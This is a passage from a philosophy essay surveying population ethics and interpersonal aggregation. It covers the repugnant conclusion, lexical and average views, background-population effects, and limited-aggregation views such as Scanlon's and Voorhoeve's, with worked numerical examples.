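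For large populations, however, the rule behaves like the average view and leads to the sadistic conclusion too. It also makes the value of a new life depend on people with no connection to it. Parfit objected that a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how many ancient Egyptians lived and how happy they were. Ted Sider devised a version that avoids the sadistic conclusion, but it can rank a population above a more equal one of the same size with higher total and average welfare. Sider seems to have rejected it for that reason.

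Critical-level views do add up value, but they first subtract a critical level from each person's welfare. If that level is 10, the 99 million newcomers at 1 count for −9 each. So for any number of people in torment, a large enough number of people with lives worth living but below the critical level would be worse. A million people at −100 are worth −110 million, for example, while 16 million people at 3 are worth −112 million. This seems reason enough to reject such views, even for someone who finds the repugnant conclusion hard to accept.

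### The step between two nearly equal levels

On a lexical view, some goods are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser goods can make up for losing the greater ones. The rule in the table ranks populations by the total welfare of people whose welfare level is above 40, and counts everybody else only to break a tie. It ranks A+ above A, since the best-off people gain, and puts Z last because nobody there is above 40. Someone who holds such a view can reject non-anti-egalitarianism without disliking equality, because they think the equalising step destroys something that the extra welfare cannot replace. Parfit favoured a view of this kind, on which losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is a change for the worse even if it brings a great net benefit.

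Lexical views are the only ones in the table that directly deny that many small goods can add up to a great one. They rank ten billion flourishing humans above any number of oysters, whether or not the oysters already exist. The main objection is that there has to be a threshold somewhere, and wherever it falls, the lives on either side of it are almost equally good. The argument goes like this:

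1. Suppose that no number of lives at level 1 is better than a million lives at level 100.
2. Suppose also that for any number of lives at one level, some larger number of lives one level down is better.
3. By the second supposition, some number of lives at 99 is better than the million at 100, some larger number at 98 is better than that, and so on down to level 1.
4. By transitivity, the lives at level 1 are better than the million at 100, which contradicts the first supposition.

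Anyone who keeps the first supposition and transitivity must therefore give up the second. At some point in the series there is a number of lives, say at 41, that no number of lives at 40 can improve on. The same argument applies even if the steps are a thousandth of a unit. Huemer uses composers to illustrate the point. Parfit admitted that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and others are only slightly inferior to Haydn, all the way down to Enya. It is hard to see how the step from Mozart to Haydn could be a small loss, both in musical value and to the listener, yet one that no amount of Haydn could make up for.

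One reply is that the argument establishes only that no number of lives just below the threshold is better, not that every number is worse. Some populations might be incomparable, which would make the break less abrupt, though the defender then has to give up completeness. Another reply is that lives differ in kind, since human beings have friendships and projects and oysters don't. But we can imagine a series of creatures between the two, each with slightly less understanding and affection than the one before, and we would again have to decide where to put the threshold.

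The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin give up transitivity instead. They think that each slightly less intense pleasure in the series is better than the one before if it lasts long enough, but that the very mild pleasure at the end is worse than the ecstasy at the start. This does not entirely remove the threshold. Rachels has acknowledged that there must still be some intensity above which a long enough pleasure can be better than an hour of ecstasy, and just below which it never can.

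Lexical views also treat badly off people harshly. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, consider a view on which each life contains amounts of superior and inferior welfare. In their example, one person enjoys opera and fine dining while many others have plenty of muzak and potatoes. The view implies that giving the first person one more minute of opera would make the outcome better, even if everyone else spent their whole lives in severe intestinal pain. A defender could avoid this by making some kinds of suffering lexically important too, but would then need a second threshold, between that suffering and suffering that is very slightly milder.

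### Whether any rule avoids the conclusion

Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, proves that no theory of the value of populations can satisfy all of a short list of intuitively appealing conditions, so these faults are not limited to a few badly designed rules. Some philosophers treat such results as evidence against moral facts. A less drastic response is to drop one of the conditions, most obviously the requirement that a theory avoid the repugnant conclusion.

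Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, argue that we should stop requiring rules to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because no plausible rule can. Economists and philosophers usually define the conclusion as a comparison between two complete populations. But every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died, so Spears and Budolfson allow for a background population of such people. On their definition, a rule implies the repugnant conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives and any slightly positive level of welfare, there is some background population to which it would be better to add enough lives at that level than to add the excellent ones.

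Their proof covers complete and transitive rankings of populations that ignore who has which level of welfare and respond smoothly to changes in welfare. The rankings must also count a change as better if someone gains, nobody loses and the population stays the same size. The proof relies mainly on two further conditions. The first, which they call Aggregation, is that as more people at some other welfare level are added to a population, a fixed group within it makes less and less difference to how well off the population is overall. One version of the second is that, if welfare is positive and equal within each of two populations, and one population is both larger and better off, that one is better.

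The average view shows how the proof works. Suppose the background population is a billion people at welfare level 0.5. Adding a million people at 100 raises the average to only 0.60, because the background population is so much larger. Adding 10 billion people with slightly good lives, at level 1, raises it to about 0.95. Adding a million people at −100 as well still leaves the average at about 0.945. The average view therefore ranks adding 10 billion slightly good lives and a million terrible ones above adding a million excellent lives. Spears and Budolfson call this the very repugnant conclusion, and they prove that every rule meeting their conditions implies it for some background population.

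In some cases the average view has more repugnant implications than the total view. Spears and Budolfson start with a background population of ten people at welfare level −10, and compare adding ten people at 9 with adding 10,000 people at 0.000001. The first option brings the average to −0.5 and the second to about −0.01, so the average view implies that adding the 10,000 barely positive lives is better. The total view ranks adding the ten good lives higher, because they add 90 units of welfare rather than 0.01.

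Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition again to include rules that fail Aggregation, such as maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member. The definition now covers tiny improvements to existing lives as well as the creation of slightly good ones. Under it, a rule has some repugnant implication if it satisfies either Aggregation or a contrasting condition that gives priority to the worst off when there are enough of them. The proof does not cover lexical views, because they do not respond smoothly to changes in welfare. For these, Budolfson and Spears rely on examples like the one about opera.

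How much Spears and Budolfson's result matters depends on what people found repugnant in the first place. If they objected to any trade of a few excellent lives for many barely good ones, the average view is no improvement on the total view. But Parfit asked us to imagine a whole world in which nothing very good remains, and someone who objects to that may be less troubled by a preference that arises only against a specially chosen background. Spears and Budolfson admit that a looser definition of repugnance will apply to more rules. They show that no rule covered by their proofs avoids every trade of this kind, though a rule could still avoid the worst ones.

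In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues (2021) also reject the requirement that an adequate theory avoid the repugnant conclusion. Their reasons differ. According to an announcement of the statement, some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but think it would not matter much if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

Huemer is among the philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and he suggests why it might seem false. People may be imagining which world they would rather live in, failing to grasp large numbers, or mistaking a life at welfare level 2 for one at −1. He notes that fifty years of ecstasy can seem better than any amount of mild pleasure, while a single second of ecstasy does not seem better than a thousand years of mild pleasure. If ecstasy were really in a different class, shortening it should not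 matter so much. This is decent evidence that our intuitions about long durations are unreliable. It counts less against the objection that whole kinds of good, such as friendship or understanding, would be lost, because that objection does not depend on imagining a very large number.

### When almost everyone is unaffected

The background population matters in practice as well as in principle. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when enough people are unaffected by a choice, many rules that do not simply add up lives rank the options just as an additive rule would. The average view is the easiest case. Suppose N unaffected people have average welfare w, and we add m people at level x. The average changes by

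(Nw + mx)/(N + m) − w = m(x − w)/(N + m).

When the background population N is much larger than the number of people added, m, the denominator hardly changes as m grows, so the effect on the average is almost proportional to m. Suppose x is one unit above w. With a background of a billion people, adding a billion raises the average by 0.5 and adding two billion raises it by 0.67, only a third more. With a background of a trillion, the increases are 0.000999 and 0.001996, so doubling the number of new people almost exactly doubles the effect. With a large enough background, the average view therefore behaves almost exactly like a critical-level view whose critical level is w, the background average.

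This undoes the protection that the average view seemed to offer humans against small minds. With nobody in the background, ten billion humans at welfare 50 beat 10¹⁵ simple creatures at 0.01. But if there are N background lives with an average welfare of 0, the humans raise the average by 5 × 10¹¹/(N + 10¹⁰) and the creatures raise it by 10¹³/(N + 10¹⁵). The creatures raise it more once N exceeds about 5.3 × 10¹³, and for very large N their contribution approaches twenty times the humans', the same ratio as on the total view.

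The real background is probably larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. If there are many civilisations elsewhere in the universe, the background could be larger still, but that is much more speculative.

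A critic might reply that a mouse should not count as a whole individual. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons cuts the figure for mammals to about 10¹³, which is below the threshold in the example. But the same weights would have to apply to the simple creatures we might add. The humans would then be protected because individuals no longer count equally, and the total view could use the same weights.

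The average welfare of the background population matters even more than its size, and we know very little about it. If it is 0.02 instead of 0, adding the simple creatures at 0.01 lowers the average, and adding the humans is better by a wide margin. If it is slightly negative, as Tarsney and Thomas think plausible for short-lived wild animals, then adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing can count as an improvement. Holders of the average view might therefore have to accept the total view's conclusion about tiny minds, or a worse one, depending on how much animals such as fish suffered in the distant past.

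They could try to avoid this by considering only the future. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who both maximise average welfare in this way can work against each other. Ann must create either one person at welfare level 0, who will die before Bob makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will live alongside the people Bob creates. Bob will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so the average from Ann's point of view is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob creates the three at 5, because the −1 lowers the average less in a larger group, and Ann's average is 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both she and Bob would prefer the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

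The convergence also affects how much the present generation should give up for future people. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people alive now with an average welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with an average of 2 who will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe that has an even chance of happening. The background population has an average of 0. On the total view, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth a sacrifice of about 0.02 units from each person alive. On the average view with no background population, it is worth only two billionths of a unit each. That rises to four millionths with a background population of 10¹³, and to about 0.02 with one of 10²⁰. Someone who adopts the average view to avoid large sacrifices for future people may therefore still have to make nearly the same sacrifices.

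### Which views escape

Tarsney and Thomas's theorems cover variable value views, which also converge with critical-level views, and many egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare. These egalitarian views converge with forms of prioritarianism, which still let small benefits add up without limit. Views that give people less weight the higher they rank in welfare converge with the total view, provided the weight never falls below some positive minimum and everyone we add is at least as well off as someone in the background population.

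If the weights shrink towards zero by a constant factor at each rank, the rule does not converge with any ordinary sum, but it has very odd results. If enough background people have welfare 100, the rule ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. Spears and Budolfson point out another problem when the background includes extremely well-off people. Each newcomer below these people moves them up the ranking, where their welfare counts for less, so the rule can favour adding one barely good life over adding many excellent ones.

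Lexical views also avoid this problem. If we compare total superior welfare first and use inferior welfare only to break ties, people who exist either way contribute the same amount to both sides, so they do not affect the comparison. This is an advantage over the average view, because a lexical view's verdict on humans and oysters does not depend on prehistoric animals. But lexical views can still require us to favour super-beneficiaries, which could have far more of the superior goods than we do.

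The remaining option is to put an upper limit on how much value there can be. If a world's value always rises with its total welfare but never exceeds some bound, outcomes are ranked exactly as they are by total welfare, so the repugnant conclusion still follows. The bound affects only choices involving risk. Suppose a total welfare of T has value T/(T + K), where K is 10¹², and compare a certain gain of 10¹² with a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 10¹⁶. Starting from zero, the certain gain is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.001, although the gamble has ten times the expected total.

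Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), argue that this caution disappears in a large universe, because humanity can make only a tiny difference to the value of everything that exists, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In the example, if the rest of the universe already contains 10²⁰ units of welfare, the gamble is again about ten times as good as the certain gain. But the result depends on the shape of the curve. If value is 1 − e^(−T/K), background welfare shrinks the value of both options by the same factor, so the certain gain remains better however large the universe is. For such a curve, the argument works only if K is much larger than anything humanity could add.

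A person could also apply the bound only to the difference that humanity makes, ignoring the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this can avoid the linear result if the bound is low enough, but they find such views implausible. These views can favour one prospect over another even when the second is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness and more likely to reach some. Combining good and bad is also a problem. If we bound them separately, then in a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, a single star's worth of bad lives could cancel more than half of the achievable value. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound, then a future with a million galaxies of suffering, and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance it, would be no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it excellent.

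## Views that compare people's claims one by one

Someone who finds no acceptable alternative to adding up welfare can still deny that the total determines what anyone ought to do. On a non-aggregative view, an agent who cannot help everyone should compare one person's claim with another's, and never weigh a group's combined claims against an individual's claim. A person has a claim against an option that would leave them worse off than another option would, and the claim is stronger the more they stand to lose.

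### Nobody suffers the sum

The usual argument for such views starts from the separateness of persons. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians apply to a whole society a principle of choice that suits a single person. I accept pain at the dentist's because I will benefit later. If I suffer the pain and other people get the benefit, nothing in my life makes up for it. Robert Nozick added in 1974 that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its greater good, only different people with their own lives. Curran applies the point to the late passengers in her railway case. There could be one great complaint against all the delays only if somebody experienced all of them, and nobody does.

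A utilitarian can agree that no single person suffers the combined harm of five deaths. To judge that five deaths are worse than one, we need only think that each death is bad. So the separateness of persons removes one reason for summing harms across people, the analogy with summing them within a single life, but it doesn't show that summing is a mistake.

John Taurek drew a more radical conclusion in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having one dose of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them needs the whole dose, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek thought he could give the drug to the one if that person was a friend. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance. He reasoned that none of the five would lose more by dying than the one would.

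He also argued that if the drug belonged to the one person, it would not be wrong for him to take it and let the five die. Taurek saw no reason why a third party should have to choose differently. But we let people favour themselves, within limits, because their own lives are at stake, and a stranger handing out medicine does not have that reason.

### Comparing claims in pairs

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case against adding up small harms. In his example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him now, whether one million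 or a hundred million people are watching.

Scanlon's general theory, contractualism, explains why. An act is wrong if any principle that permits it could reasonably be rejected by someone, and people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object at most to missing fifteen minutes of football.

This leads to a rule of pairwise comparison, under which we identify the strongest complaint that any individual has against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, quotes Thomas Nagel's description of the goal as the result that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". Suppose Jones would lose 20 units of welfare by waiting, and each viewer would lose 0.01 from the interruption. The strongest complaint against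 waiting is 20 and the strongest against the rescue is 0.01, so the rule favours the rescue. This holds even with a hundred million viewers, whose losses would total a million units, because no single viewer loses more than 0.01.

The main difficulty with the rule appears in Taurek's case. Whether we save the one or the five, the strongest complaint is a death, so the rule ranks the two options equally, and it would do so even with five thousand people in place of the five. It does not even favour saving the five over tossing a coin. Compared with the toss, saving the five for certain lowers the one's chance of survival from 50% to zero and raises the chance of each of the five from 50% to 100%, so the strongest complaints are again equal.

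Scanlon replied that an additional person can break the tie. Suppose we can save either A alone or both B and C. If we toss a coin, as we would if only A and B were in danger, C can object that we are treating the case as though he were not there. In Frances Kamm's version, which Hart (2024) discusses in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, we balance A's claim against B's and set both aside. C's claim is then unopposed, so we should save B and C.

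Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this is still aggregation. C's claim alone only ties with A's, as B's does. It makes a difference only in combination with B's, so A loses to the two claims together. A defender of balancing can answer that nobody has added two claims together to make a larger one. But A can then ask why his claim no longer counts against C's once it has been balanced against B's, when it is just as strong as C's. It is hard to answer him without appealing to the idea that two deaths are worse than one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to give weight to the number of people without counting them directly. Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé's survey of the debate, *Partial Aggregation* (2025), still lists as an open question whether theories built on individual complaints can allow any aggregation.

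It is also unclear how small a tie-breaker can be. Kamm imagines that we can either save Ann's life, or save Bob's life and cure Carl's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat is irrelevant, so we should choose as if Carl were not there. Rüger once shared this intuition but gave it up. He argues that if the reasons for saving Ann and Bob were exactly balanced, any further reason on one side should decide the choice.

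Even if tie-breaking works, it applies only when the strongest complaints are equal. If we can either save one person's life or prevent a thousand others from losing the use of their legs, the person who would die has the strongest complaint, so pairwise comparison requires us to save that person. Many people find this about as hard to accept as leaving Jones where he is.

### When a smaller claim is relevant

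Scanlon suggested a way out, that a lesser harm might count if it is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. Views of this kind are called limited aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed the suggestion into a principle that he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Each person whose welfare is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
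2. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a test for whether a claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one. In this test, the person with the weaker claim faces a single stranger with the stronger one. This person has as much concern for themselves as morality allows and as little for strangers as it requires. Their claim is relevant if and only if they could permissibly put it first.

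Suppose a public health manager can prevent either one young adult's death or some number of cases of paraplegia. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her own resources to save herself, even if a stranger will die without them. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but it isn't her duty. Claims to avoid paraplegia are therefore relevant against a claim to avoid death, and the manager can add them up. If death is a loss of 100 and paraplegia a loss of 30, three cases come to 90 and four to 120, so the manager should prevent four cases rather than the death.

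Now suppose the alternative is to spare people a mild headache, a loss of 0.0001 each. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so these claims are irrelevant. Ten million headaches add up to a loss of 1,000, ten times the loss from the death, but the manager must still save the life.

Taurek and Voorhoeve both start from the permission to save oneself. Taurek concluded from it that numbers do not matter, while Voorhoeve uses it to decide when they do. In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, he argues that each person with a sore throat, considered alone, must agree that the dying person comes first, because a sore throat is a trivial loss. If they would each lose an arm instead, everyone could permissibly put themselves first. Comparing claims in pairs would then not resolve the conflict, so Voorhoeve thinks we may resolve it by doing the most good.

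John Halstead objects that people agree in this way only if we compare their claims one at a time, which is the method in dispute. Voorhoeve replies that he is assuming, not trying to justify, that pairwise comparison has some merit, as does adding up claims. He asks which departures from pairwise comparison are most serious. This seems a fair reply, but it means that his test will not persuade a utilitarian, who thinks that each person with a headache should consider all the other headaches too.

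Supporters of limited aggregation also disagree about which smaller harms can add up to outweigh a larger one. Kamm has argued that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh a death, a view Voorhoeve considers absurd as guidance for a health service. In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64 per cent thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving a life, but that preventing headaches never should, however many there were. In the same survey, 31 per cent thought that neither should, and 4 per cent gave the utilitarian answer that both should if the numbers were large enough. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, because people interested in aggregation were more likely to respond.

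Daniel Hausman points out that every public health system spends money on minor ailments, though some of that money could go towards saving lives. This may seem to count against Voorhoeve's view. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes have serious complications, and that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that covers common complaints. The two uses of money did compete directly in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranked treatments for the poor by cost-effectiveness. They put tooth capping above treatment for life-threatening appendicitis, which caused a public outcry.

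Voorhoeve's test may not protect humans from being outweighed by very small minds. In the earlier choice between giving 50 units of welfare to each human and 0.01 to each small mind, each human's claim is five thousand times as strong. But the test depends on what each individual has a duty to give up, not directly on this ratio. If 0.01 is all the welfare a small mind will ever have, giving it up is more like giving up a life than putting up with a headache, and we do not usually think anyone has a duty to die for a stranger. A defender of limited aggregation would have to say that such a duty can exist when one life is worth much less than another, or accept that the small minds' claims are relevant.

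### From deaths to headaches in small steps

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that anyone who allows some aggregation has to allow it however much the harms differ in severity. His argument has the same form as the one against lexical views, with harms in place of lives. In a series of harms from death to a mild headache, each is only slightly less bad than the one before, and it is worse for enough people to suffer it than for one person to suffer the one before. By transitivity, enough mild headaches are worse than a death.

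The number of people needed can be less than half the world's population. Suppose each harm is half as bad as the one before, and it is always worse for three people to suffer the lesser harm than for one to suffer the greater. If death is a loss of 100, the harm after twenty steps is a loss of about 0.0001, the figure used above for a headache. The number of people is then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

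A lexical view has to reject one of the steps. Limited aggregation can accept them all, since each harm is relevant to the one before it. It can even accept the conclusion as a claim about which outcome is worse. But it denies that we ought to prevent the headaches, because "we ought to prevent this rather than that" is not transitive.

In an example from Voorhoeve, we can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia, or a billion from losing a finger. He assumes that lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If only two options are available, we should prevent the paraplegia rather than the death, the lost fingers rather than the paraplegia, and the death rather than the lost fingers. If all three are available, the fingers are irrelevant and we should prevent the paraplegia.

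Norcross, Parfit and Halstead find this perplexing. Someone who can save only the thousand or the billion should save the billion, but if she could save the dying person instead, she should save the thousand. So she has to find out whether she could save him, even though she will let him die either way.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality has the same structure. Suppose you have a spare room and would rather live alone. You have no duty to take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend, whom you once promised a long stay, asks to come. You may not refuse him just to protect your privacy, but you may refuse him in order to take in the asylum seeker. So his request means you may no longer live alone, even though you will turn him down. This is a good answer to the charge that such a pattern is irrational.

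The principle is less helpful when choices come one after another. Suppose a rescuer is about to save the dying person when she gets a chance to save the thousand instead, and takes it. Later, when the dying person is beyond help, she switches again to save the billion. She has followed the principle each time, but she has saved fingers and let someone die, which the principle would have forbidden in a single choice. Joe Horton has raised a related objection about choices that involve both risk and several decisions. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) shows that the problem arises without risk, and that the conflict is between limited aggregation and certain principles about choice over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with common intuitions about when people may put themselves first.

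Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, avoid the cycle by using a fixed threshold for how serious a claim must be, regardless of what it competes with. But a sharp threshold is also the main problem with lexical views.

### Mixed groups and Horton's dilemma

Many real choices are between groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Hart assumes that two claims at one level of severity balance one claim at the next level up. If a lost finger counts as 1, a lost limb counts as 2, paraplegia as 4 and death as 8. He also assumes that a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it, so a lost limb is relevant to death but a lost finger is not.

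Patrick Tomlin noticed that "the strongest competing claim" is ambiguous when groups are mixed. It could mean the strongest claim in either group, or the strongest in the opposing group. Rüger explains why both readings cause trouble, and Hart's scale can illustrate the problem with the first. If we can save either 1,000 fingers or 100 limbs, the fingers win by 1,000 to 200. If we add a dying person to the finger group, the fingers become irrelevant on the first reading. Adding a life we can save therefore makes that group lose by 8 to 200.

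If we decide whether a claim counts by comparing it only with the strongest claim in the opposing group, we treat equal claims unequally. Suppose five lost limbs outweigh one death by 10 to 8, and we then add ten lost fingers to each side. The fingers on the dying person's side count because they are compared with lost limbs, but the fingers on the other side don't because they are compared with a death. The dying person's side now wins by 18 to 10.

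Horton argued in 2018 that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma" in cases like these. Hart illustrates it with four groups, which can be paired in two ways:

| First group | Second group | Group to save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death (8) | 5 limbs (10) | Second |
| 100 paraplegias (400) | 1,000 fingers (1,000) | Second |
| 1 death (8) | 1,000 fingers (irrelevant) | First |
| 100 paraplegias (400) | 5 limbs (10) | First |

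In the case of the death against the 1,000 fingers, we should save the dying person. Suppose 100 people facing paraplegia now join the dying person's group, and five people facing the loss of a limb join the other. The first group has gained claims worth 400, and the second claims worth only 10. But if we match the five limbs with the death, they outweigh it, which leaves the fingers to outweigh the paraplegia. The dying person's group then loses, although it has gained far more than the other group. Hart considers this horn of the dilemma devastating, and thinks we should reject any view that has this result.

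To avoid the first horn, we have to save the dying person and the 100 people facing paraplegia. The second horn is that these two groups then win together even though each loses separately, the death to the limbs and the paraplegia to the fingers. Horton seems to think that a view could avoid the second horn by accepting the first. Hart shows that it could not, because the last two rows of the table combine the same four groups and favour the opposite side. Whatever a view implies about the combined case, it will reverse its verdicts about one set of pairs.

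Hart therefore denies that groups that win separately must also win when combined. A football team of weaker players can beat a team of stronger ones by playing well together, and claims interact too, because the relevance of each depends on the others. He proposes that we match claims with the closest relevant claims on the other side. In the combined case, we match the lost limbs with the paraplegia, which outweighs them. That leaves no relevant claim to weigh against the death. Hart thinks this is more respectful because we can explain to the people we do not save that we were preventing losses similar to theirs.

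Horton anticipated such a response with an example in which one pair of buttons saves either the dying person or the limbs, and another saves either the people facing paraplegia or the fingers. Someone whose arms are too short to reach both pairs at once seems to face two separate choices, while someone with longer arms faces a combined one. It would be absurd if arm length determined whom a person should save. Hart replies that groups are combined only if saving one prevents us from saving another. Both people therefore face separate choices, because pressing a button in one pair does not limit which button they can press in the other.

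This deals with the buttons, but Hart still has to accept that hospital administrators could change who should live by merging wards, even though no patient's condition changes. He can explain that merging the wards matters because saving the fingers then means letting someone die, which it didn't before. I therefore think Horton's dilemma is a serious problem for Hart's view but doesn't refute it.

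Rüger offers a simpler version of limited aggregation. If one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, we should help that person. Otherwise we should bring about the best outcome. This solves Tomlin's problems because it adds up either all the claims or none of them. But in Hart's example, once the five people with limbs at stake have joined those with fingers at stake, the dying person no longer has much more at stake than each person on the other side. All the claims then count, and the dying person's group loses by 408 to 1,010, which is the result Hart finds devastating.

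Rüger's view has another awkward implication. Suppose we can either save two people from death, or save one other person from death and cure many sore throats. Because a life is at stake on each side, Rüger's rule is to bring about the best outcome, and with enough sore throats that means letting two people die instead of one. He accepts this, but it is very close to letting sore throats outweigh a life, which limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

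### The two tyrannies

Economists have studied the same conflict in ranking distributions of welfare across a society. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) describe the tyranny of aggregation, in which tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. They prove that if we rule this out and accept replication invariance, we get the opposite tyranny, in which the worst-off have absolute priority. Replication invariance requires the ranking of two distributions to stay the same if we replace each person in both with the same number of copies.

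For example, suppose that a gain of 1 to one of the poorest people always outweighs a loss of 0.1 to each of any number of rich people. Now copy a society with one poor person a hundred times. If we help the hundred poor people in turn, each of them gains 1, and each rich person loses 0.1 a hundred times, or 10 altogether. If that is an improvement, replication invariance implies that the original society also improves when its one poor person gains 1 and everyone else loses 10. With more copies, the loss can be larger. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's full result also assumes that it is better if everyone is better off, and no worse if we reduce the gap between two people without changing their total.

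One might hope to avoid the problem by giving up replication invariance. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves that this isn't always enough. No transitive ranking can satisfy both of the following principles and also count an outcome as better whenever everyone is better off:

- Non-aggregation: a large enough gain to one of the poorest people outweighs a small loss to each of any number of rich people.
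- Aggregation: a large enough gain to each of some fixed number of people outweighs a small loss to one person.

Suppose a large gain is 10, a small loss is 1, and the fixed number of people is three. The society has 11 poor people and 363 rich ones.

| Stage | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 100 |
| Each poor person gains 10 in turn, and every rich person loses 1 each time | 30 | 89 |
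| Each poor person loses 1 eleven times, and three different rich people gain 10 each time | 19 | 99 |

The first principle supports each of the 11 changes in the first round, and the second supports each of the 121 changes in the second. By transitivity, the final distribution is at least as good as the original one, even though everybody is worse off by 1.

This is a problem for pure pairwise comparison as well as for limited aggregation. In each of the 132 changes, someone gains 10 and others lose only 1 each, so a rule that measures claims by the size of the gain or loss supports every change. As Sakamoto notes, proposals like Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's avoid contradiction because they are not transitive. But an agent who makes the changes one at a time still leaves everyone worse off. She could avoid this by considering the whole series in advance, but then she would have to reject some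 changes that her rule supports when they are considered separately.

Sakamoto's solution is to weaken the aggregation principle so that it applies only when a large enough proportion of the population gains. He constructs a ranking that satisfies this version, non-aggregation and several standard conditions. The value of a distribution is

V = λ × Σ(wᵢ − θ), over everyone below θ, + (1 − λ) × average welfare,

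where θ is a poverty line and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can depend on the size of the population. If λ is 0.2, a gain of 10 to a person who remains poor adds about 2, while a loss of 1 to everyone else subtracts at most 0.8. Small gains to well-off people affect only the average, so they cannot outweigh a large loss to a poor person however many people receive them. In the example above, the second round never starts. A poor person's loss of 1 subtracts 0.2, and gains of 10 to three people out of 374 add only about 0.06.

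The ranking violates replication invariance, because copying a society multiplies the total shortfall of the poor but leaves the average unchanged. It also permits a large sacrifice by one person for large gains to others. With a poverty line of 0 and the same λ, it places a huge society in which one person is at −100 and everyone else at 200 above one in which that person is at 0 and everyone else at 100, with values of about 140 and 80. Sakamoto finds this unacceptable and suggests limiting how much a well-off person's welfare can count, though large gains to such people would then count for almost nothing.

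### The best outcome and the right choice

Most recent defenders of limited aggregation do not dispute the total view's ranking of outcomes. Rüger assumes for simplicity that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare, and treats limited aggregation only as a view about what we should choose. He quotes Voorhoeve, who admits that following it will sometimes have "costs in terms of impersonal goodness". So if enough people are watching the match, these defenders would have to agree that it is better if Jones suffers until the match is over, although it would be wrong to leave him there.

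This concession creates a problem when a rescue fails. Suppose the rescuers try to turn off the transmitter but the switch is stuck, and the viewers see the whole match. Nobody has acted wrongly, and on the total view the outcome is better than if the switch had worked. Many people who think the rescuers should help Jones would not agree that it was fortunate they failed. A contractualist can avoid the problem by refusing to rank outcomes, since, as Curran notes, contractualism does not include a theory of which outcomes are better. Someone who does rank them could adopt a lexical view, but would then have to defend its threshold.

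If the total still matters, it may override individual claims when it is large enough. Rüger observes that most people believe in a duty not to lie but would accept a lie if the existence of the universe depended on it. He worries that such duties could have little or no role in choices that affect the distant future, where so much is at stake. If the duty to rescue Jones has exceptions too, a large enough audience would justify leaving him in pain. Defenders of non-aggregative views must therefore hold that this duty is absolute when only small claims oppose it, even though they allow exceptions to most other duties.

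## Small risks to many people and people who may never exist

The rescuers in Scanlon's transmitter case know what each person stands to lose, but most real choices only change people's chances. A view that compares claims therefore needs a rule for the strength of a claim against a risk. This rule matters a great deal when numbers are large, because the total view can require sacrifices for vast populations that we have only a tiny chance of helping.

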